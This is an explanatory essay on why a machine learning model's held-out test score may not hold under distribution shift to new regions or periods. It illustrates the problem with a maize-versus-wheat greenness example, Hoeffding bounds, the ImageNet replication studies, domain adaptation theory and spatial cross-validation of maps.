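# Why a machine learning model's test score may not hold in new places and times

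## What does a held-out test score promise?

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. A training procedure searches for a rule that fits a collection of past cases, such as a rule for telling a tumour from healthy tissue or a flooded field from a dry one. People test the model on further cases that were not used in training, and the share it gets right or wrong is its test score. Hospitals, weather services and map-makers then use the model on patients, days and places that were in neither collection. Whether the score still holds there depends on how closely the new cases resemble the old ones, which the test does not measure. People therefore have to make a uniformity assumption, which is that the target (the data, place or period in which they use the model) resembles the training and test data closely enough for the score to carry over.

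### Training and the held-out split

Suppose a model has to tell maize from wheat using only each field's greenness in a July satellite image, measured from 0 for bare soil to 1 for dense leaf. Most wheat has ripened and yellowed by then, while maize is still growing. Somebody has walked eight fields in one county and recorded the crop in each. These records are the ground truth, the true outcomes used to check predictions. In order of greenness, the fields are wheat at 0.21, 0.28 and 0.35, maize at 0.44, wheat at 0.52, and maize at 0.58, 0.63 and 0.71. The model classifies every field above a single greenness cut-off as maize.

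Training means choosing the cut-off, which requires a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Let the loss be 1 for the wrong crop and 0 for the right one. The average loss over the training examples is called the empirical risk. A cut-off of 0.30 gets two of the eight fields wrong, so its empirical risk is 25%. A cut-off of 0.40 gets one wrong, which gives 12.5%, and no cut-off does better. Choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data is called empirical risk minimisation. Large neural networks are trained the same way, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of one cut-off.

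A user cares instead about the average loss over all the fields the model might be used on. *Generalization*, a chapter of the open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that nobody can calculate this average exactly, because nobody has the formula for the distribution that produces the fields. The training error is a poor substitute, since the procedure chose the cut-off to suit those eight fields. So developers set aside some examples before training, called held-out data, and apply the finished rule to them. If they hold out 200 fields from the same county and the same July, and the rule gets 30 of them wrong, its held-out error is 15%. (Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by splitting one dataset repeatedly, so that each part serves in turn as held-out data.) Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick"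 on which machine learning depends.

Theorists can derive guarantees about a model's performance from its size and type before anyone tests it. For deep neural networks, though, these guarantees would require an impractical number of examples, perhaps trillions, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*. In practice, such networks often do well after training on thousands. This is partly why practitioners tend to skip the advance guarantee and rely so heavily on held-out test scores.

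### What the score guarantees

Suppose the held-out examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed probability distribution. The measured error r is then the average of n losses, each with expected value R, the true error. By chance, r may be lower or higher than R. In 1963, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved an inequality that limits the probability of a large difference between the two.

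The argument is short. Let Z be the loss on one held-out example, somewhere between 0 and 1. For r to exceed R by t or more, the n differences Z − R must add up to at least nt. Pick any positive number s. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its own mean, the chance of this is at most the mean of exp(s × the sum of the differences), divided by exp(snt). Because the draws are independent, that mean breaks up into a product of n separate means, and Hoeffding showed that each of these is at most exp(s²/8) when Z stays between 0 and 1. The bound is now exp(ns²/8 − snt). It is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). The same reasoning covers the case in which r falls short of R, and adding the two chances gives

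P(|r − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin at 95% confidence, t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test examples, t is 0.0136, so the true error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. With the 200 fields, the margin is 9.6 points, so the rule's measured error of 15% is consistent with a true error of 6% or 24%. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data.

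The formula does not depend on the kind of model or the shape of the distribution, so a one-number cut-off and a network with a billion parameters get the same margin from the same test set. The guarantee does require a fixed model, a test set that played no part in choosing that model, and a target with the same distribution as the test set.

Keeping the model fixed is easy, but if developers retrain it after the test, the score applies only to the old version. Keeping the test set out of the choice of model is harder. Anyone who tries many models on one test set and keeps the best will favour models that got lucky on it. For models fixed in advance, the effect is small. Dividing the 5% chance of error among 1,000 models widens the margin for the best of them on 10,000 examples from 1.4 points to about 2.3. But developers usually look at the score, adjust the model and look again, and Miller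 (2022) explains in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the usual guarantee then no longer holds. Miller rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a popular test of question answering about Wikipedia articles, after more than five years of heavy reuse and found no evidence that models had overfitted to the old one. He attributes this to competing models making very similar predictions, which leaves less room for lucky picks. So reusing a test set seems to do less harm than one might fear, at least on well-known benchmarks.

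R is the error under the distribution that produced the held-out data. If the target has a different distribution, the user needs the model's error under that distribution instead. A bigger test set doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate of R more precise.

Statisticians can weaken the "i.i.d." assumption to exchangeability, which requires only that the examples have the same joint probability in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent, since each ace dealt makes another ace less likely. Shuffling a pool of data and cutting it in two makes the halves exchangeable whatever the pool contains, which is why random splits are convenient. But the shuffle includes only the cases in the pool, so it doesn't make next year's fields exchangeable with this year's.

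Nickel (2024) writes in *No free delivery service* that a held-out test infers a model's error on the target rather than measuring it, and that the inference is sound when researchers draw a large enough test set at random from the target. But much modern data is collected passively. For example, a film service has ratings mostly for the films it chose to show. Nickel proves that tests on such data are invalid for most of the system in question. His theorem covers recommendation and question answering, where a few items attract most of the data, and applying it to maps or hospitals would take separate work.

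### Ways in which a target can differ

A distribution shift is any difference between the training and target distributions. The maize rule can illustrate the main types. Greenness separates the two crops well at the ends of the scale and badly in the middle, roughly between 0.4 and 0.55. Suppose the rule is used in a county with poorer soil, where many more fields have middling greenness, but a field of any given greenness is as likely to be maize as before. This is called covariate shift, because the frequency of the inputs changes while the relation of output to input stays the same. The rule is still as accurate as before at each level of greenness, but its overall error rate rises because the 15% was an average over the old mix of fields.

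Suppose instead that the rule moves north, where wheat is still green in July. A greenness of 0.6 used to mean maize and now often means wheat. This change in the relation between input and output is called concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the name for the same drink varies by region. The chapter also describes label shift, in which the outputs change in frequency (farmers sow more maize, say) but each crop looks the same as before. A real move can mix all of these. It can also bring inputs from outside the training distribution's support, which is the set of inputs that the distribution can produce. A greenness of 0.9 would be outside it if no field in the old county could reach that value. Prediction for such inputs is a form of extrapolation, which means prediction about inputs, places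 or times that the training data do not cover.

Satellite images show a change in the mix of greenness before anyone visits a field, but they may not show a change in what greenness means. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog a cat, while all the pictures stay the same. Nobody could tell from the pictures that anything had changed. The chapter concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

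Shifts can also arise before a model leaves the laboratory. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. The company had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A model could have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, because students differ from elderly patients in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. A random held-out split would have confirmed that accuracy, since the healthy samples in both halves would have come from students. The score would have been a poor guide to the test's accuracy among the men a doctor would actually test.

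### Weak contracts

Programmers speak of a contract when a piece of software's specification is all that its users need to know. Léon Bottou, then a researcher at Facebook, applied the word to trained models in *Two big challenges in machine learning* (Bottou, 2015), a keynote at ICML, a major machine learning conference. He compared two programmers. One uses a sorting routine in an inventive way, and the program works because the routine sorts any data, however strange. The other is just as inventive with a trained object recogniser, but the program fails because the recogniser receives images unlike those in its test set and outputs nonsense. Collecting new data and retraining may or may not fix the problem.

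Bottou called what the recogniser offers a "weak contract". He imagined a product that detects 1,000 categories of object "with less than 1% errors". He said this claim refers to one specific test set, and the guarantee is lost if the distribution of images changes. The errors may also all fall on a few kinds of picture rather than at random, as the maize rule's errors fall on fields of middling greenness, and a user with many pictures of those kinds will see an error rate far above 1%.

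Engineers can write a stronger contract for some tasks. For example, a programmer can prove that an algorithm correctly checks whether a drawn shape is all in one piece, because that property has an exact mathematical definition. There is no such definition of looking like a mouse, so developers supply many examples instead of a specification. Bottou granted that ordinary software also breaks its contracts sometimes, but less often. He wanted a model's data to match the conditions of its use, and complained that nobody checks this for very large, automatically collected datasets.

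### Two inferences

*Human Induction in Machine Learning*, a 2021 survey by Spelda and Stritecky, adopts Bottou's word "contract". In their account, the contract between people and a model takes effect once the model's error on held-out data is acceptably low, and people may then rely on the model in use. This could be called the train-test contract. Spelda and Stritecky noticed that it contains two inferences, which they attribute to different parties.

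A model learns a general rule from its training data, and the held-out score measures how often that rule is right on other cases. People who expect the same score in a new place or use are making a further inference. They assume the new setting will resemble the test data because earlier ones have. The score holds beyond the held-out data only if that assumption is right. If it is wrong, the score is still correct for the held-out data but is little guide to performance elsewhere.

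One inference can have much more evidence behind it than the other. For the maize rule, the model's inference rests on 200 fields. The human inference is about whole counties and whole summers, and the developers have seen only one county in one summer. With n = 1, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points, which is no information, and even that assumes the county was picked at random. Visiting 10,000 fields in the same county that summer would make the score more precise, but n would still be 1 for the human inference. What could justify the human inference at all is an old question in philosophy, known as Hume's problem of induction.

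Spelda and Stritecky worry most about "elsewheres" in space and time, their term for phenomena too distant to observe directly, so the ground truth is unavailable. One example is imaging remote celestial bodies from sparse and noisy radio-telescope data, where a model fills the gaps with what it has learned from synthetic or everyday images. Another is reconstructing ancient climates from traces in ice cores, tree rings, corals and lake mud.

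The same gap occurs in more ordinary cases, so it helps to use "elsewhere" more widely, for any place or period from which the training data contain no examples. The northern county is an elsewhere, and so is next July. The true outcomes may become known later or never. Someone can eventually check how well the maize rule worked in those fields, but nobody can measure Pliocene temperatures directly. When the model makes its prediction, though, the two users are in much the same position, because each has a test score from a different place or period.

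### The second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much can go wrong when new data is as close to the original test data as people can make it. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark for image recognition. The team built a second test set for it by following the original procedure. They took new pictures from the same website, Flickr, with a similar range of upload dates. They then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to confirm what each picture showed, using instructions that followed the original ones. The team ran more than 60 existing models on the resulting 10,000 images.

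All the models did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points in most cases. The model that scored best on the original test fell from 82.9% correct to 72.2%. AlexNet, an influential early network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Hoeffding's margin for 10,000 images is 1.4 points, and the exact method the team used gives 1 point or less, so the chance selection of images cannot explain a gap this large.

The models' ranking, by contrast, changed little. The top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but most others stayed within a place or two. Accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old test minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one.

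That slope helped to identify the cause. If years of tuning against the old test set had inflated the scores, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a penalty that hit all models equally, but they thought a difference between the two distributions much more likely. To support this, they assembled three test sets from one pool of candidate pictures, all correctly labelled, which differed in how readily workers had picked each image as an example of its category. Models scored on average 2.1 points higher than on the original test on the set with the most readily picked images, 3.2 points lower on a set with a looser threshold, and 11.8 points lower on the set matched to the original.

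*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the matched set's extra difficulty to the matching itself. Recht's team had estimated each picture's "selection frequency", the share of workers who picked it, from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The fresh Flickr pool probably held many more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs, so a high estimate for a Flickr picture was more likely to be luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time, which makes the kept coins look two-headed. With 40 workers per picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could account for all but about 3.6 points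 of the drop, which they estimated at 11.7 points.

This clears up a good part of the mystery, and I don't think it should reassure anyone who relies on a test score. — 

The people who built the second test set knew which property of the pictures mattered, measured it, and believed they had matched it, but they still got a harder distribution.

These percentages are out of date, since the models date from 2018 or earlier and by 2022 the best accuracy Miller cited on the original ImageNet test was 91%. The pattern has lasted longer. Miller evaluated more than 100,000 models on over 60 distribution shifts in images and text, and in most cases again found a large drop in accuracy and a nearly straight-line relationship between old and new accuracy. On SQuAD, scores fell across a broad range of models when the questions concerned text from sources other than Wikipedia, but the models often kept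 their ranking. A held-out score is therefore better evidence about which of two models to choose than about how often the chosen one will be wrong, which is mostly what a doctor or a map user needs to know. Even the ranking is not fully reliable, because the link between old and new accuracy was weaker on some of the shifts Miller examined.

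## Why are new places and times harder than other changes in the data?

The second ImageNet test used new photographs from the same website as the first, and its makers could pay for as many labels as they needed. A model used in another region or decade usually has neither advantage. Its training data include nothing from that place or time, the nearest records may be too distant to help, and the true outcomes arrive late, if at all. Other kinds of shift can involve any of these difficulties, but a new place or time tends to involve all of them.

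### No overlap

Suppose P is the distribution behind the test data, Q is the one behind the target, and every loss lies between 0 and 1. When the distribution changes, some cases become more common and others rarer. At worst, the model has a loss of 1 on every case that becomes more common and 0 on every case that becomes rarer. The average loss then rises by exactly the amount of probability that has moved. Statisticians call this amount the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), and it equals the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any set of cases. So the errors under the two distributions satisfy

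R(Q) ≤ R(P) + TV(P, Q).

Suppose 20% of the fields in the maize rule's old county have middling greenness, and the rule gets half of those wrong and one in sixteen of the others, for an overall error of 15%. In the county with poorer soil, 50% of fields are middling, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance is 0.30, so the error there cannot exceed 45%. The actual error is about 28%.

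A developer could have calculated the 28% with importance weights, without visiting the new county. Each case's weight is its target density divided by its training density. Middling fields get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and the weighted average of the old losses is 28%.

If the inputs also include each field's coordinates, the total variation distance is 1, because every field in the test data lies inside the old county and every target field lies outside it. The inequality then limits the new error to 115%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Adding the date has the same effect, since no record from last July has next July's date. The importance weights are also undefined at the new coordinates, where the training density is zero, so reweighting the old fields cannot make them represent fields in the north.

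*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) proposes an error bound that depends on how much of the target's range of inputs the training data covers. It argues that penalising differences in how common those inputs are is often wasteful. By that standard, the poor-soil county is a mild case, since the old county has fields at every level of greenness found there. A new location is a severe case as long as location counts as an input, because the training data has no examples from it.

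### One shift, two descriptions

Leaving out the coordinates restores the overlap, since a greenness of 0.6 occurs in both counties, but the counties still differ. Suppose that among fields with this greenness, 95% are maize in warm valleys and 40% are maize in cool ones, where wheat ripens late. These percentages hold everywhere, but nobody has recorded the warmth. If nine in ten such fields in the old county lie in warm valleys, about 90% of the fields with this greenness there are maize. If only one in ten does in the north, the share is about 46%. Somebody with records of warmth would see this as covariate shift, because the mix of valleys changed, while somebody with only the greenness would see concept shift, because the share of maize at the same greenness changed.

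Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound with a separate term for each description. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, writes a version of it in total variation distance. (The original uses a distance twice as large.) Leaving aside a term for sampling error, it has the form

target error ≤ source error + distance between the inputs + average difference between the labelling rules.

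"Source" here means the training distribution. If the inputs include coordinates, the distance between the inputs is 1, and the difference between the labelling rules can be 0 because a single rule that takes account of location can be right in both counties. Dropping the coordinates may make the distance between the inputs small, but the labelling rules then differ by 44 points at a greenness of 0.6. Anyone can see the distance between the inputs, but measuring the difference between the rules requires crop records from the north.

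The philosopher David Corfield writes in *Projection and Projectability* that extending a regularity to other times or places involves a covariate shift if time or place counts as an input. He adds that all learning faces covariate shift if "input" is defined broadly enough. People ignore most of these differences in inputs, often rightly. He imagines handwritten digits whose top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. If that pixel has no bearing on the digit, dropping it removes the shift.

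Place and date are sometimes like that pixel and sometimes not. Corfield's example for time is the claim that all leaves observed this year are green. Plenty of observations from May to July support it, but nobody expects it to hold in November. People know this because they know about trees, and no statistic computed from the summer's leaves could replace that knowledge.

Burt, Shen and Broderick (2024), in *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings*, object that a spatial mismatch is often not covariate shift as statisticians define it. The usual theory treats training and target sites as random draws from two distributions, with a limit on the ratio of their densities. But a map's target sites are fixed points on a grid, and in one air pollution application they were 28 counties in the north-eastern United States. The disagreement is partly about what "covariate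 shift" means, since Corfield is concerned with which quantities change, and Burt and colleagues with whether existing theorems apply. Burt and colleagues seem to be right about the theorems, because guarantees that assume the two distributions overlap don't apply to a new region just because the change is called covariate shift.

### What neighbours are worth

Even when the test data doesn't overlap with a new place, results from nearby sites can give some information about the error there. Burt and colleagues assume that a model's average loss changes by no more than a fixed amount L per unit of distance. If L is half a percentage point per kilometre, the error rate at a site 10 km from a well-tested one is at most 5 points higher. At 200 km the limit is 100 points, which doesn't help because an error rate can't rise by more than that anyway.

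Nearby training data helps a model predict because values close together in space or time tend to be alike, which is called autocorrelation. Suppose a quantity such as soil moisture has the same mean and variance everywhere, and two sites d kilometres apart have a correlation of ρ = exp(−d/50). A very simple model copies the value at the nearest training site. Its mean squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance. The usual score for such predictions is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance, so perfect predictions score 1 and always predicting the mean scores 0. The copying model's R² is 2ρ − 1.

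| Distance to nearest training site | Correlation | R² of copying | R² of the best mix with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 20 km | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 50 km | 0.37 | −0.26 | 0.14 |
| 200 km | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

At 5 km this model looks good, though it contains no knowledge of soil, rain or anything else. At 200 km it does far worse than predicting the mean every time. The last column shows a more careful model, which moves the copied value towards the mean as the correlation falls and has an R² of ρ². This model does no worse than predicting the mean, but at 200 km it does no better either, and a new region may well have a different mean. A test with held-out sites scattered among the training sites measures performance in the top row of the table, a known problem in validating maps.

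Predicting the future is also harder because all the records come from before the date being predicted. Consider a random walk, a quantity that changes each day by an independent random step with mean zero and variance s². If yesterday's and tomorrow's values are known, the best guess for today is their average. The error is half the difference between two steps, so its variance is s²/2. For a date 30 days ahead, the best forecast is the latest known value, and the error is the sum of 30 steps, with variance 30s². This variance is 60 times as large, which makes the typical error nearly eight times as large.

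Distance from the data explains only part of this difference. If the records stop for 60 days and then resume, the middle day is also 30 days from the nearest record, but the error variance there is 15s², half that of the 30-day forecast. Hiding random days from a long record tests how well a model fills one-day gaps, which is much easier than forecasting.

### Millions of records, few cases

Autocorrelation also means that a large dataset can contain very little independent evidence. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 fields in each of ten regions. A cloudy season or unusual soil affects many fields at once, so the model's errors on any two fields in the same region have a correlation of 0.05. This correlation multiplies the variance of the average error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of fields per region and ρ is the correlation. The factor here is about 5,000, so the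 million fields give about as precise an estimate of the average error across regions as 200 independent fields would.

Adding another ten million fields from the same ten regions would leave that figure at 200, because it cannot exceed the number of regions divided by the correlation. Adding ten more regions would double it. Even this assumes that the regions were chosen at random, which they rarely are. The problem is worse for time, because there is only one history to sample from.

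More records of the same kind also fail to separate causes that always occur together. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, discusses the old theory that epidemics came from miasma, or bad air. Foul surroundings did predict disease, and sanitation often improved health, so the everyday evidence fit both bad air and germs. New evidence that separated the smells from exposure to particular microbes settled the question, which more cases of the same kind might not have done.

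McCormick writes about scientific explanation, but prediction has the same problem when a model is used somewhere new. In a city where every foul-smelling street also has dirty water, a model that relies on smell and one that relies on water make the same predictions and get the same test score. In a town with a bad smell and clean water, their predictions differ, and no number of records from the first city would show which model is right.

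### When the model's form decides

Very different kinds of flexible model tend to agree where there is training data, because they all fit the same points, but elsewhere they have no points to fit. McCormick shows that when data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, they do not determine how a flexible model behaves in the rest of that space unless someone adds constraints. In practice, the constraint is often just the form of the model, which the developer may have chosen for other reasons.

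Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training data run from x = 0 to x = 2, and the user wants a prediction at x = 4, where the true value is 16. A decision tree uses a series of cut-offs to sort inputs into groups and predicts the average outcome in each group. Every input above the last cut-off falls into the same group, so the tree predicts about 4, the value at the edge of the data. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) note in *Engression* that random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees, also typically give a constant prediction beyond the training data. They add that this can be an advantage, since the predictions never leave the range of outcomes already observed.

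Each unit in a ReLU neural network outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one on unchanged, so the network's predictions form a line with many kinks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that this line becomes almost straight soon after leaving the training range, along any direction from the origin. When they fitted straight lines to the predictions there, R² was always above 0.99. A network that kept its slope from the edge of the data would predict 12 at x = 4. They also proved that at distance t from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. The proof covers only infinitely wide networks with two layers, but their experiments showed the same behaviour at various depths and widths. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

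The models could extrapolate a straight-line relation only if the training data extended in every direction. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training, or when some inputs only took values of one sign. A model applied to new places and times can face both problems, because the year is constant in training data from a single year and latitude has only one sign in data from one hemisphere.

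The type of unit affects which relations a network can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one did not. So a developer can succeed by building in the right shape, but has to know roughly what that shape is, and the data from the old place may not show it.

Shen and Meinshausen describe networks as less orderly, calling their behaviour outside the training data arbitrary. They trained networks to predict one air pollutant from another, using only the quarter of the records where the second pollutant was lowest. The networhad between three and nine layers, and each design was trained from ten random starts. Their predictions agreed closely within the range of the training data but spread in all directions beyond it, and the spread was wider in networks with more layers. The two findings are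 compatible if each network's predictions follow a fairly straight line outside the data but the slope differs between networks.

Shen and Meinshausen compare assumptions by their extrapolation uncertainty. This is the most that two functions can differ at distance δ from the data if both satisfy the assumption and agree everywhere within the data. For straight lines it is zero. For functions whose slope never exceeds L in either direction, it is 2Lδ, because one function can rise by Lδ while the other falls by Lδ. For example, if temperature changes by at most 0.1°C per kilometre, two maps that agree up to the edge of the data can differ by as much as 40°C at a point 200 km beyond it. If we know only that the functions never fall, the uncertainty is infinite, because one can stay flat while the other rises by any amount.

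Their own method, engression, can predict somewhat beyond the data because of what it assumes about noise. Models usually assume that noise is added to the outcome, as in Y = g(X) + η. Engression can instead use Y = g(X + η), which adds noise to the input before applying the function g. A record at the edge of the data will then sometimes have an outcome that belongs to an input beyond the edge, so the scatter of outcomes gives information about outcomes there. If g is smooth and always rises or always falls, and the noise has no upper or lower limit, the pattern of outcomes within the data determines the pattern everywhere. With the usual kind of noise, the same assumptions about g leave infinite uncertainty about outcomes beyond the data. On the pollution data, engression's predictions stayed accurate for some distance past the edge, then drifted from the true values.

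Recent theory gives more conditions of this type. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) gives a guarantee when the process that generates the data is smooth and reversible and the target is within a limited distance of the training support. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) covers new interventions that combine those in the training data. It includes a counterexample in which training varies two factors and the new case changes a third. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) covers training data in which only one input at a time differs from zero, and a target in which all the inputs vary together. For example, a region may have had dry years and hot years but never a year that was both.

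The strongest-looking result of this type concerns analytic functions, a very smooth class that includes polynomials and sine waves. *ANGLE* (2026) relies on the fact that two analytic functions that agree on the training support must agree throughout a connected domain around it. But the agreement must be exact, and real data never establish that. Adding 0.001x¹⁰ to an analytic function changes it by at most 0.001 between x = −1 and x = 1, which no ordinary measurement would detect, but by about 59 at x = 3. More generally, *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) states that extrapolation needs structural assumptions that tie the unseen conditions to the observed ones.

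### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A poor extrapolation does less damage if people soon find out about it. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that moves to a new user, who starts marking messages by hand. The developer can add these few marked messages to the old training data. The more weight they get in training, the less the difference between the old user and the new one matters.

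The maize rule can't be checked until someone visits the northern fields. A team that issues a 30-year forecast every year will have made 30 before it can check the first, and a century contains only three 30-year periods that don't overlap. For the distant past, the outcomes never become available. Spelda and Stritecky point out that many possible phenomena fit the sparse traces that remain. If a model settles on the wrong one, there may be no visible error.

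Unlabelled data from the target are often plentiful even when outcomes are missing, as with satellite images of the north. How far they can stand in for outcomes is the subject of the best-known result in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to any rule h from a chosen family, such as all cut-offs on greenness:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½D + sampling term + λ.

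The divergence, D, measures how much the two places differ in the share of their data that falls where two rules of the family can disagree. Two cut-offs disagree about exactly those fields whose greenness lies between them, so ½D is the largest difference between the counties in the share of fields within any one range of greenness. For the poor-soil county that difference is 30 points, and developers can measure it without knowing which crops the fields contain. For other families, developers can approximate D by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger D is. If the rules may use latitude, the classifier separates the counties perfectly and ½D reaches its maximum of 1, as the total variation distance did.

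The sampling term accounts for the finite number of unlabelled examples. It grows as the family becomes more flexible and shrinks as the samples get larger. With a million images from each county and 95% confidence, it is about 2 points for cut-offs.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule in the family can achieve. It is large when no single cut-off works in both counties. Estimating it requires outcomes from the target. In the poor-soil example, if no other cut-off does better across the two counties, λ is 15 + 28 = 43 points. The whole bound is then about 90%, while the true error is 28%, so the bound is far too loose to forecast an error rate. It does separate the part of the problem that unlabelled data can address from the part that they can't.

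Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for the tasks they had in mind, since parts of speech are largely stable across types of document. Crops, diseases and rivers depend on many local conditions that the inputs leave out, so the expectation is less reasonable for them.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid the need for λ without some further assumption. Twelve plots along a road, numbered 0 to 11, illustrate their argument. A surveyor visits the odd-numbered plots and finds wheat in all of them. The target is the even-numbered plots, which all contain maize. The condition for covariate shift holds because no plot is in both sets, so none has two different labels. As the number of plots along the same road grows, the positions of the two sets also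 become almost identical. Even so, a cut-off that puts every odd plot on the wheat side will be wrong about every even plot except perhaps the first.

Suppose the even plots are either all maize or all wheat. In both cases, the learner receives the same labels for the odd plots and the same positions for the even ones. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it gets at least half the even plots wrong. More data of the same kind would not help. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift combined with either a small divergence or a small λ alone is not enough to guarantee success. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, with or without covariate shift. Their examples still work if each missing case has a tiny probability, so the difficulty doesn't require a complete absence of overlap. They also show that reweighting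 the training data can ruin a rule that was working.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found that in certain settings most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target.

These are worst cases, and real farmers don't arrange their crops to make a model fail. If neighbouring plots tend to have the same crop, the wheat the surveyor found is good evidence about the plots in between. But that is an added assumption about the target, like Burt's limit on how fast errors change with distance, and it also becomes weaker when the target is farther away.

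### Does distance predict failure?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) challenges the common view that models succeed by interpolating among their training examples and fail when they have to extrapolate. The paper defines interpolation as making a prediction for a new point that lies within the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. Most new points lie within the hull in one or two dimensions, but almost none do in high dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall within the hull only if the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

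Real images show a similar pattern. A well-known image network summarises each picture as 512 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues picked some of these numbers at random and checked how many ImageNet test pictures fell within the hull of the training pictures. The share was 90% with ten of the numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Image models still get most of the pictures outside the hull right, so lying outside it doesn't by itself mean that a model will fail.

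*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, lie outside the convex hull of the training set, but not very far outside. The distance is about 27% of the hull's diameter. How far a point lies outside the hull may still matter, even if simply being outside does not.

The reply also concerns a different situation from a new region. Test images in these collections come from much the same distribution as the training images. They lie outside the hull of one finite sample, but another sample from the same distribution could have included them. Hoeffding's guarantee holds for such images wherever they fall relative to the hull, but not for fields in a county that the sampling could never have reached.

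Still, Balestriero and colleagues are right that geometry alone is a poor guide, and other results support them. The rule fails almost completely between the odd and even plots, even though they are next to each other, while a network that has learned a truly straight-line relation from sufficiently varied data can be right at any distance. The maize rule may work better on a field 500 km away with the same soil, climate and sowing dates than on one 20 km away across a mountain range.

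## Why do random splits overstate the accuracy of maps?

Scientists can't weigh every tree in a forest or count the worms in every field, so they measure at scattered sites and use a model to fill in the rest. For each site, they look up variables that are available everywhere, such as rainfall, elevation and the colour of the vegetation in satellite images. They train the model to predict the measured quantity from these variables, then apply it to every square on the map, including the many that nobody has visited.

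Measurement sites seldom follow a plan that covers the whole map. Map-makers often pool measurements from earlier projects, which tend to cluster around research sites in a few countries (Rolf, 2023, *Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML*). Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, give the example of a world map of nematodes, tiny worms that live in soil. The map shows predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia, although its makers had no training data from either region.

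A map made with a machine learning model usually comes with an accuracy score from random cross-validation. When the training sites are clustered, this score measures how well the model predicts places right beside its training data, but most of the map is farther away.

### Three ways to hold data back

In random cross-validation, map-makers randomly divide the sites into groups called folds, usually ten. They train a model on nine folds, predict the tenth, and repeat until every site has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. Suppose the sites are one-kilometre squares in a fully surveyed patch of forest, where each square has eight neighbours. The chance that all eight are in the same fold as the central square is about one in 100 million. Almost every test square therefore touches a training square, and because of autocorrelation the two are likely to be similar.

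In spatial block cross-validation, map-makers divide the region with a grid, or group neighbouring sites into clusters, and hold out one block or cluster at a time. Sites in the middle of a block are then far from the training data, but a site at the edge may still be close to a training site in the next block. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) adds that a regular grid can put unrelated places in one block, such as two populations on opposite sides of a river.

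Buffered leave-one-out validation sets a minimum distance between the test site and the training data. The map-makers pick one test site, draw a circle around it, train a model only on sites outside the circle, and predict the value at the test site. Repeating this for many sites and with larger circles shows how accuracy falls with distance. The method takes a lot of computing because every combination of site and radius needs a new model.

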